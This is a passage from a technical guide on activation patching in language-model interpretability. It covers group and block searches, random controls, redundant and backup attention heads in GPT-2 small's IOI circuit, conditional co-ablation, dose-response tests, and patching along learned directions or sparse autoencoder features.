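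A small joint effect therefore doesn't show that the members of a large group are unimportant. Before dismissing the group, the researcher should split it in half and patch each half separately. Plotting the joint effect for nested groups of increasing size is more informative than testing one size. If the last token is the same in both prompts and the groups consist of heads patched at all positions, the curve must end at the total effect, but it can exceed that value for smaller groups.

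### Choosing the groups

Different groupings answer different questions, so it makes sense to try more than one.

| Grouping | Example | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | All heads in layer 9 | At what depth the contributions lie | Heads in one layer may work against each other |
| Component type | All MLP layers | Which type of component the effect depends on | Components of the other type respond to the patch |
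| Hypothesised function | All heads that attend to the repeated name | Whether components with the same role matter together | It finds only what the researcher thought of |
| Fixed blocks | Neurons shuffled into blocks of 64 | Whether a few components hold most of the effect | Components that work together land in different blocks |
| Random subsets | Each neuron included with a probability of 10% | Average effects across many contexts | It takes many runs |

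Grouping by layer or component type is a good starting point because it needs no hypothesis and few runs. Grouping by function is the most useful when components may duplicate each other, since duplicates should have similar attention patterns or write similar information. Vaidvanathan and colleagues caution that this similarity is only a guide, because three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were noised.

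A researcher who picks the members by their scores has to measure the joint effect on new prompts, or selection will inflate it.

### Block and hierarchical search

When there is no hypothesis to work from, fixed blocks allow a systematic search. Kramár and colleagues describe the procedure for a single prompt pair:

1. Shuffle the components and divide them into blocks of equal size.
2. Patch each block jointly and record the size of its effect.
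3. Open the block with the largest effect and patch its members one at a time.
4. Continue with the next largest block until the compute budget runs out.

For N components in blocks of size B, testing every block takes N/B passes, and opening k of them to patch their components individually takes kB more. Smaller blocks increase the first number and reduce the second, and the total is lowest when B is the square root of N/k. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons at each token position, so patching them individually at the last position takes 36,864 passes. The next table shows how many passes a search takes if it opens ten blocks.

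| Block size | Passes to test all blocks | Passes to open ten blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,304 | 160 | 2,464 |
| 61 | 605 | 610 | 1,215 |
| 192 | 192 | 1,920 | 2,112 |
| 1,024 | 36 | 10,240 | 10,276 |

Hierarchical search avoids having to choose one group size. It patches a few large blocks and divides each into smaller ones, then patches the parts of the block with the largest effect first. It repeats this until it reaches single components. If one neuron has the whole effect and the search splits each block in half, it can find that neuron in about 32 passes, two for each of 16 splits. If all neurons contribute equally, no branch looks better than another. Following every branch to the end would take almost 74,000 passes, twice as many as patching the neurons one by one.

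The first round is often enough to explain low scores. If one random block has most of the effect, the original scan probably missed an important component. If all the blocks have similar effects, the contributions are spread out, and splitting the blocks will only reproduce the low scores. If patching each block alone has almost no effect but patching them all together has one, the components interact.

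This reasoning assumes that effects within a block roughly add up. Opposing effects in the same block can cancel, but a second shuffle will often separate them. Reshuffling helps much less with duplicate neurons, because with 192 blocks, two given neurons have only about a 0.5% chance of being in the same block, and when they are in different blocks, each can compensate when the other is patched.

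Random subsets handle interactions somewhat better. In this method, each run patches a new subset that includes every component with probability p. The estimate for a component is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't. Kramár and colleagues prove that if components interact only in pairs, the expected value is

estimate = single effect + p × (sum of the component's interactions with all others)

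The second term, which they treat as a bias, can also be useful. Suppose a head has no effect when patched alone but has an interaction of 1 logit with its duplicate. Its expected estimate is 0.1 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. An estimate that grows with p suggests interactions that single patches can't reveal, although larger subsets also make the estimates noisier.

Each random-subset run provides information about every component and can use a different prompt pair, so adding prompts doesn't multiply the compute needed, whereas in a block search compute grows in proportion to the number of pairs. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend blocks for one prompt pair and random subsets for many. In their tests on Pythia models, both methods found the important components faster than exhaustive patching, but attribution patching was faster still. Group searches are most useful where the gradient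 estimate is in doubt, such as for whole layers in a long prompt.

### Random groups as controls

Patching a large group changes many activations at once and can damage the output whatever the group's role. Every joint effect therefore needs a comparison with random groups that have

- the same number of components, of the same type, in each layer;
- the same token positions;
- the same replacement values and prompts.

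Matching the layers matters because a patch changes the input to every later layer, so a patch in an earlier layer has more layers to act through. The number of random groups limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the chosen group were no different from 20 random ones, it would still have the largest effect one time in 21, or about 5% of the time. With 99 random groups, this falls to 1%.

If random groups have as large an effect as the chosen group, the choice of components made no difference. This counts against a proposed circuit, but is expected if the contributions are spread evenly over those layers. In that case, testing random groups of several sizes shows how many components are needed to produce a given share of the total effect.

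### All subsets of twelve neurons

Random controls can't show whether a group processes the content of the prompt. In the clearest example, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) measured every subset of selected groups of 12 MLP neurons, 4,096 subsets per group. Each group contained the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the six next best by gradient estimate.

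In the first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting the 12 neurons to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons from the same layers changed almost nothing. The effects were almost perfectly additive, and the group had similar effects on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the group helps the model answer these questions.

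However, when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the logit difference changed by 1% or less. The activations have a typical size of 2.53 but typically differ by only 0.12 from their average on other questions. Zeroing them therefore removes a nearly constant signal that the model depends on, whereas resampling leaves it in place.

The neurons matter for producing the answer, but there is no evidence that they carry information about which answer is right. A scan with matched prompts would give them low scores, as it would any component that behaves the same way on both prompts.

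The second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, Yavuz patched 12 neurons with their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. The models then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one on 28 of 32 questions. Patching 12 random neurons never produced this result.

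The full group was rarely necessary. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. This happened on 13 of the 15 questions where the model's original margin was below 4 logits, but on only 4 of the 13 with larger margins. When the margin is small, many different patches can change the answer, so disjoint subsets are weak evidence of duplication. The cut-off of 4 logits is tentative because Yavuz chose it after seeing some of the results.

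Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons showed a clear interaction, but the effects of subsets were about a fifth smaller than the sums of the neurons' individual effects. This near-additivity may not extend to neurons with low scores, because the selection favoured neurons that matter individually and could have missed those that matter only in combination. Measurement noise of up to 0.5 logits could also have hidden small interactions.

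As a further control, Yavuz used a patch from an unrelated two-step question. It lowered the margin by 85% to 92% of its original size, compared with 152% to 189% for the matching patch, so part of the effect was a general disruption of the answer. Yavuz recommends using such a content-matched control in addition to random neurons. However, Yavuz drew only one random group per question, which is too few for a firm comparison.

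### Small sets that appear to be sufficient

Faithfulness tests show whether a group of components can reproduce the full model's output by itself. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) ran such tests on flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows a map of the real one. The model has 604 classes of connection between cell types, few enough to remove each one separately and rank them exactly. To pass, a set of connections had to reproduce the full model's output on at least six of eight clips of moving patterns.

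When all other connections were set to zero, the effects of individual connections were a poor guide to which sets would be sufficient. In the median of ten models, a sufficient set required the top 320 connections when ranked by exact effect, and all 604 when ranked by first-order gradient estimates. A greedy search, which adds whichever connection improves the result most, found no sufficient set within 60 connections in any of the models.

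Small sets of connections can seem sufficient when the replacement values themselves carry information about the input. Dhawan also tested a different replacement, setting the current through each removed connection to its average over the same clip in the intact model. The greedy search then succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of the 16 sets contained any path from the model's light receptors to its output, and a set without such a path can't carry visual information to the output. The information came from the averages, which differ from clip to clip and so identify the clip.

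Averages from other clips avoid this leak, and Dhawan used them for the main analysis. In a language model, averaging a component's activation over the tokens of the tested prompt could leak information the same way. A simple safeguard is to check that a proposed circuit connects the changed words to the output.

The success criterion can also produce misleadingly small sets. When Dhawan required only that a set keep more than 80% of the output on one clip, with no upper limit, the search found sets of two to eight connections. These sets passed the stricter test on at most two of the eight clips. Removing most of a network can amplify its output, so a faithfulness score well above 100% is a warning sign and shouldn't count as success.

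Grouping by cell type found sets of connections that the search over single connections had missed. In this comparison, a set succeeded if it preserved the direction preferences of at least six of eight types of motion-sensitive cell. Starting from a fixed core, adding four to nine whole cell types succeeded in six of ten models. Adding up to 60 single connections never succeeded. The successful cell types had added 71 to 164 connections, but only 13 to 31 remained after Dhawan removed the unnecessary ones.

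In those six models, some set of fewer than 60 added connections was therefore sufficient. The search probably missed these sets because its score counts whole cell types, so most single additions left the score unchanged. Patching larger units first and then pruning them can avoid this problem. The criterion was still lenient, since it ignored the strength of the cells' responses. When Dhawan also required roughly normal strength, only two of the six successful groups of cell types passed.

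Comparison with random groups was an even more lenient test. A group based on the fly's known motion pathways outscored all 20 random groups of the same size in 35 of 50 models but met the criterion in only four. Nearly all the random groups scored zero, so a group could usually beat them by preserving the preferences of a single cell type.

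## Testing for redundant and compensating components

Two components may perform the same function at the same time, or one may perform it while the other contributes little until the first is disabled, as with the name movers and backup heads in the IOI task. A test that finds simultaneous duplicates can miss a backup that is inactive in the intact model.

### AND and OR arrangements

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies a component's incoming connections by how they combine. In an AND gate, the component works only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough, and in an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount.

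They illustrate this with a toy model in which two attention heads feed a single unit. Each head outputs 1 when active and 0 when removed, except that the second head outputs 1.5 when active in the ADDER version. The unit receives the sum x of the heads' outputs and computes max(0, x − 1) for AND, 1 − max(0, 1 − x) for OR, and max(0, x) for ADDER. The table lists the effects on the unit's output.

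| Arrangement | Noising one head | Noising both | Denoising one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 1 or 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 |

Noising one head of an OR gate has no effect because the other head still supplies the signal, and denoising one head of an AND gate has no effect because the other head is still corrupted. These zeros are the exact effects, so more precise scoring doesn't help. The gradient is also zero in both cases, so attribution patching misses the same heads.

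A greedy search permanently removes unimportant connections as it goes, so once it has dropped one head of an OR gate, the other becomes essential and stays. The resulting circuit includes only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the order of testing.

Chen and colleagues therefore build two circuits with the same number of connections, one by noising and the other by denoising. They label a connection AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if it appears in both. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, almost all the OR connections into a component came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

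The labels depend on where the researcher cuts off each circuit. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections appear only in the noising circuit and get labelled AND. The counts also vary with the search method. One method found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while the other two methods found far fewer OR connections. The counts therefore don't show how redundant the model is.

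Running both noising and denoising scans can still miss every relevant component. Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that the receiving component connects directly to the output. Suppose instead that the answer needs (A or B) and (C or D). Noising any one of the four changes nothing, because its partner still satisfies that half of the condition. Denoising any one also changes nothing, because the other half is still unmet. All four components score zero in both scans, although the total effect is 1. Their effects appear only when they are patched in pairs. Noising A and B together removes the answer, and denoising A and C together restores it.

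### Why a faithful circuit can leave out duplicates

A circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour with only one member of each OR gate, so a high faithfulness score is no evidence that the circuit includes the other members. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, adding denoising made little difference to faithfulness for two of three search methods. It improved faithfulness for the third, the gradient method, which finds no members of an OR gate by noising.

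Removing the circuit from the model is a better test. If the model still performs the task, something outside the circuit can also perform it. Chen and colleagues ran this test on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. Removing the combined circuits reduced performance more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size, and the gap was largest for the gradient method.

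They also repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between the resulting circuits. For 5,000-connection IOI circuits found by a learned mask, two noising-only circuits differed from each other by about 510 more connections on average than two combined circuits did. The gap was 127 for the greedy search and 14.5 for the gradient method. So one task can yield many different circuits, at least partly because the search picks arbitrarily among interchangeable connections. A component's low score in one such circuit may only mean that the search happened to keep its duplicate.

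### Overdetermination and preemption

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that the problem lies in the kind of test, and that philosophers of causation have long known about it. Patching is a counterfactual test of whether the output would have been different without a component. This test is misleading when an effect has several sufficient causes. If two people throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would break it, the bottle still breaks when one throw is removed, so by this test neither throw broke it.

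Philosophers call this overdetermination. In preemption, one cause acts first and prevents the other from acting, as when the first rock breaks the bottle before the second arrives. Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption because the active component suppresses the backup's contribution.

If a backup component only partly compensates for the loss of the active one, a search by single ablations can find the active component but not the backup. If the backup fully restored the answer, removing the active component would change nothing either, and both would score zero.

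Preemption is nevertheless easier to investigate than overdetermination, which gives researchers no first component to start from. With preemption, they can remove the component they have found and look for others that become important. Mueller recommends testing in both directions and searching over sets of components. He also recommends varied prompts, because two components with different roles can look interchangeable on a narrow task. For example, one neuron might detect geographical terms and another political ones, and both might make the same country names more likely. Prompts that contain only one kind of term would separate them.

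Mueller argues that researchers can miss a partly redundant component even when effects are continuous and the component has a measurable one, because they discard effects below a threshold. He concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when components have the same effect, their effects usually add up. A year later, Chen and colleagues found OR connections that come closer to an example, but in GPT-2 small. The evidence for preemption is much stronger than the evidence for simultaneous overdetermination.

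### Backup heads, the Hydra effect and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by knocking out the three name movers of the IOI circuit, after which eight other heads contributed more to the output in favor of the correct name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures this compensation by each head's direct effect on the logit difference, meaning the effect that travels only through the residual stream.

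| Heads | Direct effect, intact model | Direct effect, name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.17 |

The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The paper attributes this small drop to the backup heads, but by its own figures they supply about half of the compensation. The rest comes from heads outside the documented backup group, whose net effect favored the wrong answer before the removal and the right answer afterwards.

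Some of these are probably the negative name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2024) showed that one of them, L10H7, suppresses whichever token the model is currently predicting. When the name movers no longer promote "Mary", L10H7 has less to suppress, and the answer recovers even if no other head copies the name.

Compensation also occurs between whole layers. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described it in Chinchilla 7B and named it the Hydra effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that late MLP layers in that model erase the top token, a form of opposition similar to copy suppression.

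*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Part of it came from a small number of MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output, and do so less when that head is removed. Another part came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. If removing a head shrinks the stream by 5%, normalisation scales up everything that remains by about 5%, including other components' contributions to the answer.

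### Conditional co-ablation

Removing the eight backup heads together lowers the logit difference by only 0.30, about as much as removing the three name movers. Removing all eleven heads lowers it by 1.30, so someone who tested either group alone would wrongly conclude that it hardly matters.

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, abbreviated CoAx, looks for backups by measuring which components gain importance once a known set has gone. The researcher supplies this primary set and then

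1. runs the intact model and saves its logits and probabilities;
2. removes each candidate alone and records the change in the logits;
3. removes the whole primary set and saves the resulting logits as a second reference;
4. removes each candidate in addition to the primary set and records the change from that reference;
5. subtracts the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.

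"Removing" means setting a head's output to zero. The size of a change v in the logits is its variance under the intact model's probabilities p:

size(v) = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ

This ignores a shift that affects all logits equally and gives more weight to tokens with higher predicted probability. With only two possible tokens and a logit difference of 2, the formula reduces to 0.105 times the squared change in the logit difference. A head that changes the difference by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.8 after the removal gets a score of 0.067 − 0.001 = 0.066. Because the change is squared, a head that does more harm after the removal also scores high, so the sign of its effect needs a separate check.

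For 141 candidate heads, the procedure takes 283 forward passes per prompt in addition to the intact run. These passes cover every interaction between a candidate and the primary set without testing the combinations separately.

### Why scores from the intact model can fail

The paper proves that no score based on a component's activation, gradient and single effect in the intact model can always tell a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The proof constructs a model with one of each, b and n, both with an activation of 1. Let q be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed. The output is

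logits = base + [q + (1 − q) · b] · w

where w is the change in the logits that produces the right answer. Component n appears nowhere in the formula.

With the primary set present, q = 1 and the bracket equals 1 regardless of b, so removing b changes nothing and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of n, so neither measurement distinguishes b from n. With the primary set removed, the bracket equals b. Removing b as well then destroys the answer, while removing n still has no effect.

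The result shows that such models can exist, but not that trained models contain perfectly dormant backups. Denoising can still reveal b in this construction. If a corrupted prompt switches off the primary path, restoring b's clean activation brings the answer back. Denoising is less suitable for the backup heads of GPT-2 small because their outputs change when the name movers are removed. It restores their outputs from the intact run, in which they contributed little.

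### How well it recovers the known backups

The main test checked whether CoAx would rank the eight documented backup heads above the other 133 candidates. The measure is ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head from the other candidates, so 0.5 is chance.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching, intact model | 0.650 |
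| GradDrop, the best intact-model attribution method | 0.665 |
| Removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Change in attribution patching score | 0.911 |
| Change in GradDrop score | 0.938 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing scans before and after the removal, because a scan done only after it also picks up heads that already mattered. The comparison works almost as well with gradients, so it is practical even when there are too many components to remove one by one.

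A method can have a high ROC-AUC and still rank heads that aren't backups near the top. Four of the eight documented backups were among CoAx's top eight heads, and six were in its top twenty. None were in GradDrop's top eight. The labels also favour methods of this kind, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by knocking out the name movers. In a test on five weak name-copying heads that were chosen without removing anything, CoAx still reached 0.983, while removing each head from the intact model reached 0.444. The 0.444 is less informative, because these heads were chosen partly for their small direct effect in the intact model.

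The ranking depends on removing the name movers specifically. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, the paper selected the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, recovery fell to about 0.40, so a general disturbance of similar size doesn't expose the backups.

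Evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, CoAx scores correlated positively with a separate measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12. Another test, in eight other models, removed the main induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, together with ten heads chosen by each method. CoAx's choices did more damage than random ones in every model, and the most damage of any method in four. Averaged over model families, GradDrop's choices did slightly more damage than CoAx's, at 6.86 times the damage from random choices compared with 6.70. So far, CoAx has therefore shown a large advantage over intact-model scores only on the IOI backup heads.

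### Finding a primary set when every score is low

CoAx starts from a component that the researcher already considers important, and a scan with uniformly low scores doesn't identify one. The researcher can find candidates with three other measurements.

- **Direct effects on the output.** Multiplying a head's output by the difference between the output matrix's columns for "Mary" and "John" gives its direct effect, after allowing for the final normalisation. One forward pass is enough for all heads. The three name movers have a combined direct effect of 2.52 logits, but their single effects under removal add up to only 0.30. Compensation can therefore make heads look unimportant under removal without hiding what they write.
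- **Denoising.** This finds simultaneous duplicates if the rest of the pathway can use the restored signal. The name mover L9H9, whose effect was about nine times as large under denoising as under noising, would be an obvious candidate.
- **Grouped patches.** If a group's joint effect clearly exceeds the sum of its members' effects, the researcher can remove half of the group and score the other half again.

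Ahmad and colleagues point out that direct effects become a less reliable measure for components further from the output, and suggest that this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers. A duplicated head in an early layer could have no direct effect at all if only later heads use its output.

Knowledge of the task can narrow the choice of heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* selected heads that attend from the last word to the right name and copy what they attend to. The three with the largest direct effects were exactly the three documented name movers. The backups also attend to the right name, giving it 19% of their attention on average, compared with 3% for other heads. Ranking heads by this attention alone identifies the backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.96. Once a researcher knows what one member of the group does, looking for other heads that do the same may work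 as well as removing heads.

The primary set can be incomplete. CoAx recovered the backups as well with one of the three name movers as with all three (0.94). Adding unrelated heads to the correct set lowered recovery to 0.92 with one and 0.74 with four. Starting with one or two strong candidates is therefore better than starting with a long list.

A new task has no labelled backups, so the researcher can't use them to check whether the primary set was right. One check is to remove the primary set and freeze the proposed backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they can't respond to the removal. Freezing the documented backups lowered the result by a further 0.57 logits, and freezing CoAx's top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads produced an average drop of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so a single random group would be a poor control.

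A large loss from freezing heads doesn't show that they take over the missing function. Freezing GradDrop's top eight heads caused a loss of 1.36, though none of them is a documented backup. Showing that heads take over the function would also require evidence from their attention patterns and direct effects that they do the same job as the primary set.

Scores can also look low in a second scan. After the name movers were removed, the average backup head's individual effect only doubled, from about 0.05 to 0.10 logits, because eight heads shared the compensation. Each head's score should be compared with its own effect before the removal and with the joint effect of the highest-ranked heads.

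### A switch or a fixed gain

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a compensating component already responds to the main component in the intact model, by a fixed amount called its gain. In their account, removing the main component only reveals this response, although the word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails.

Complete removal can't distinguish the two accounts, because it measures a single point. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal gradually. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged factual statements true or false, and each statement had a partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they identified one or two core neurons. Replacing these neurons' activations with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the total effect.

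For a core neuron with midpoint m between its activations on the two statements, and a difference Δ (partner minus original), they set

activation = m − λΔ/2

The dose λ is +1 for the original activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the partner's activation. At each dose, they replaced a later neuron's activation with its value on the partner statement, where the core neuron had been set by the same rule. The fall in the logit difference is the later neuron's contribution. They found that it follows a straight line between −1 and +1:

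contribution = own part + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues call a neuron a counterweight if its slope γ is negative, meaning that it contributes more as the core signal weakens. Of 81 neurons and other directions that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron's contribution in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1 to +3.9 over the full range of doses, which extended well beyond −1. This neuron already reduced support for the right answer in the intact model, where a component that was inactive until the core weakened should have had no effect.

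The lines were fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested at +½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of a neuron's response range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

This is weaker evidence for a straight line than it appears, because the measurement is biased towards one. The core neurons' values on the two statements are always equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides. If the core's influence on the later neuron adds to that of the other inputs, comparing the statements cancels any curvature that is the same on both sides. The three fitted doses would then lie on a line even if the response were curved. Only the half doses test the shape of the response, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that other smooth curves could pass through those points too.

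### The dose experiment on the IOI heads

The same experiment on GPT-2 small changed the name movers L9H9 and L9H6 together, using 300 prompt pairs. Of ten later heads in the published circuit, seven followed a line with a negative slope. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.886, and the next steepest was −0.127. L10H7 accounts for about 70% of the sum of the seven slopes. This is only a rough estimate of its share of the compensation, since the heads also affect one another, but it supports the view that reduced suppression is a large part of the compensation on this task.

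Two backups, L10H1 and L10H6, showed no measurable response. By contrast, when *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed all three name movers, L10H6's direct effect tripled from 0.07 to 0.21. Ahmad and colleagues changed only two name movers and measured the effect through all later layers instead of the direct effect. These differences could explain why the results for L10H6 disagree.

The tenth head, L11H10, had a curved response. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled L10H7, the curve became a line, which suggests that L11H10 had been responding mainly through that head.

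CoAx provides the best independent evidence for a gradual response. It scaled down the outputs of all three name movers in steps and measured the backups at each step.

| Name mover output removed | Logit difference | Size of backup outputs, relative to intact | Average single effect of a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.583 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 2.502 | 1.038 | 0.062 |
| 50% | 2.441 | 1.077 | 0.076 |
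| 75% | 2.398 | 1.114 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 2.357 | 1.150 | 0.104 |

Both measures of the backup heads rise in nearly equal steps, with no sign of a threshold. This experiment lacks the symmetry that favours a linear result in the other experiment. For these heads, a proportional response fits much better than an all-or-nothing one.

The two papers are also closer in theory than their language suggests. In CoAx's constructed example, removing b causes a loss of (1 − q) · w, which is linear in q, so a backup can look dormant in the intact model while following a fixed rule. The eight IOI backups support the right name in the intact model, but less than they do after the name movers are removed, so a negative slope does not mean that a head opposes the answer.

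Ahmad and colleagues claim, contrary to Rushing and Nanda, that self-repair has a single explanation. Their evidence better supports a common form of response than a common mechanism, because a head that suppresses less and a head that copies more can both respond linearly for different reasons. The role of normalisation is also unsettled. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. In CoAx, holding the normalisation scale fixed removed about 19% of the backups' growth in effect. Both figures are small, but they come from different tasks and measures.

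The fixed-gain account has been tested on few cases. The main experiment covers one task at one token position, and its neurons were selected because they promote or suppress words related to truth. The IOI test includes only ten heads. Without the intact dose, two of the seven heads fail the test, and one head that the intervention shouldn't have affected passes. The response levels off below −1.

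### How much of the effect remains

Claims about the strength of compensation are hard to compare because they use different denominators. When CoAx removed the name movers in the IOI task, 89% of the logit difference remained. The loss of 0.28 logits was also only 11% of the 2.52 logits that the name movers had been writing directly. The 89% measures how well the model still performs, while the 11% shows how far the noising score understates the heads' direct contribution.

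| Intervention | Share remaining | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers knocked out by Wang and colleagues | 95% | Logit difference |
| Name movers set to zero | 89% | Logit difference |
| Name movers set to zero, backups frozen at intact outputs | 67% | Logit difference |
| Name movers and backups set to zero | 49% | Logit difference |
| Core neurons set to the partner statement's activations | 43% to 47% | Total effect, true/false task |

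The third and fourth rows separate two effects that joint removal combines. Freezing the backups removes only their response to the loss of the name movers, while setting them to zero also removes what they contributed before that loss. A researcher can therefore freeze the backups to measure self-repair, or set them to zero to measure how much the whole group matters.

Other components may have been supporting the answer all along, so the remaining 49% is not necessarily compensation. The same applies to the last row, where the core neurons were only part of the mechanism.

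The replacement value also affects compensation because it determines how much the component's output changes. Replacing a name mover's output with its mean puts it near the midpoint between the two prompts' activations on average, but not on every prompt. For L9H6, Ahmad and colleagues found that the mean fell outside the range between those activations for 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for L9H9. Two studies that both report mean replacement can therefore measure different amounts of compensation in the same model, and no standard factor can convert a low noising score into the effect that noising would have had without self-repair.

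## Changing the unit of analysis

Scores can also be low because of how the researcher divides the network into units. If the model stores a variable as a pattern across many neurons, patching one neuron at a time gives each only a small share of the effect. Patching the whole pattern at once may show a large effect.

### A variable spread over 100 neurons

Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, and the model stores whether a subject is singular or plural along a direction d with a weight of 0.1 on every neuron. (The squared weights add up to 1, so d has length 1.) Between the two prompts, the activation moves 10 units along d, which changes each neuron by 1. The later layers respond linearly, with 0.4 logits per unit along d, or 0.04 logits per unit of a single neuron. Patching one neuron therefore changes the metric by 0.04 logits, one hundredth of the total effect of 4. Patching the direction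 gives

patched activation = h + (d · δ) d

where h is the current activation and δ is the change between the prompts. This moves all the neurons together and recovers the full 4 logits.

Patching the 100 neurons as a group also gives 4 logits, so the joint effect can't show whether they hold one variable or 100 separate contributions. A direction that works on one prompt pair can't distinguish these cases either, because patching along δ always reproduces the full patch. The same direction has to work on many pairs, including pairs not used to find it.

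In this example, changing the unit only redistributes the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of an activation's perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, to a first-order approximation. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

### The alternatives and what they require

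| Unit | What the researcher patches or scores | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One hidden unit of an MLP layer | No training | A variable may be spread over many neurons |
| Learned subspace | The part of an activation along one or more directions | A hypothesis about the variable and many prompt pairs | The search may find a direction the model doesn't normally use |
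| Sparse autoencoder feature | One of the features that together approximate an activation | A trained autoencoder for each site | The approximation leaves an error |
| Transcoder feature | One feature of a network that imitates an MLP layer | A trained transcoder for each layer | The imitation also leaves an error |
| Edge | The signal that one component sends to another | Scores for pairs of components | There are far more scores |

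*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a subspace by gradient descent. The researcher first states which variable the model might use and how the answer should change with it. The search then patches activations along a trial direction and adjusts the direction until the model gives the predicted answers. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. In plain DAS, the researcher must search manually for the number of dimensions, while a version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

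Even a perfect result may identify a unit that can be divided further. The original DAS study found a representation that perfectly matched whether one word entails another, but that representation could be split into parts that encode the identity of the words.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) give an example of low scores from units that are too small in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They used DAS to look for a representation of the repeated name's position in the IOI task. In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, accuracy was 0% for each head individually but about 48% for a direction across the layer's whole attention output. No head could flip the answer alone, but that doesn't mean the heads contribute nothing.

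### Why an effect can remain in the reconstruction error

In a sparse autoencoder, only a few features are active at once. These features only approximate an activation, and the remainder, called the reconstruction error, can account for most of the effect.

An autoencoder can omit a variable that affects the output, because training penalises the size of the reconstruction error regardless of its effect on the output. Suppose an activation has a squared length of 100, and the variable of interest contributes 1. An autoencoder that omits the variable still reconstructs 99% of the squared length. But if the metric changes by 2 logits per unit along the omitted direction, and the variable moves by 1 unit between the prompts, patching every feature misses 2 logits of the effect.

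*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* keeps the autoencoders' error fixed at its clean value, so that the model gives the same output with the autoencoders inserted as without them. The features' scores therefore leave out any effect that runs through the error. To measure how much is missing, the researcher can patch all the features of one layer's residual stream at every position. If the result falls short of the total effect, the difference is due to the error.

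Feature scans also contain many zeros by design. In that study, Gemma-2-2B has 425,984 features across 26 layers, but only about 10,700 to 31,100 differ between the two prompts in a given example. The other 93% or more score exactly zero, so the median is zero regardless of how concentrated the effect is. Training can also split one broad concept into several narrower features, which divides the concept's effect again.

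### How concentrated effects are in neurons and features

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) built circuits from autoencoder features on the grounds that heads and neurons are hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) later found that neurons can give circuits as small as features do, although many researchers had expected features to give smaller ones.

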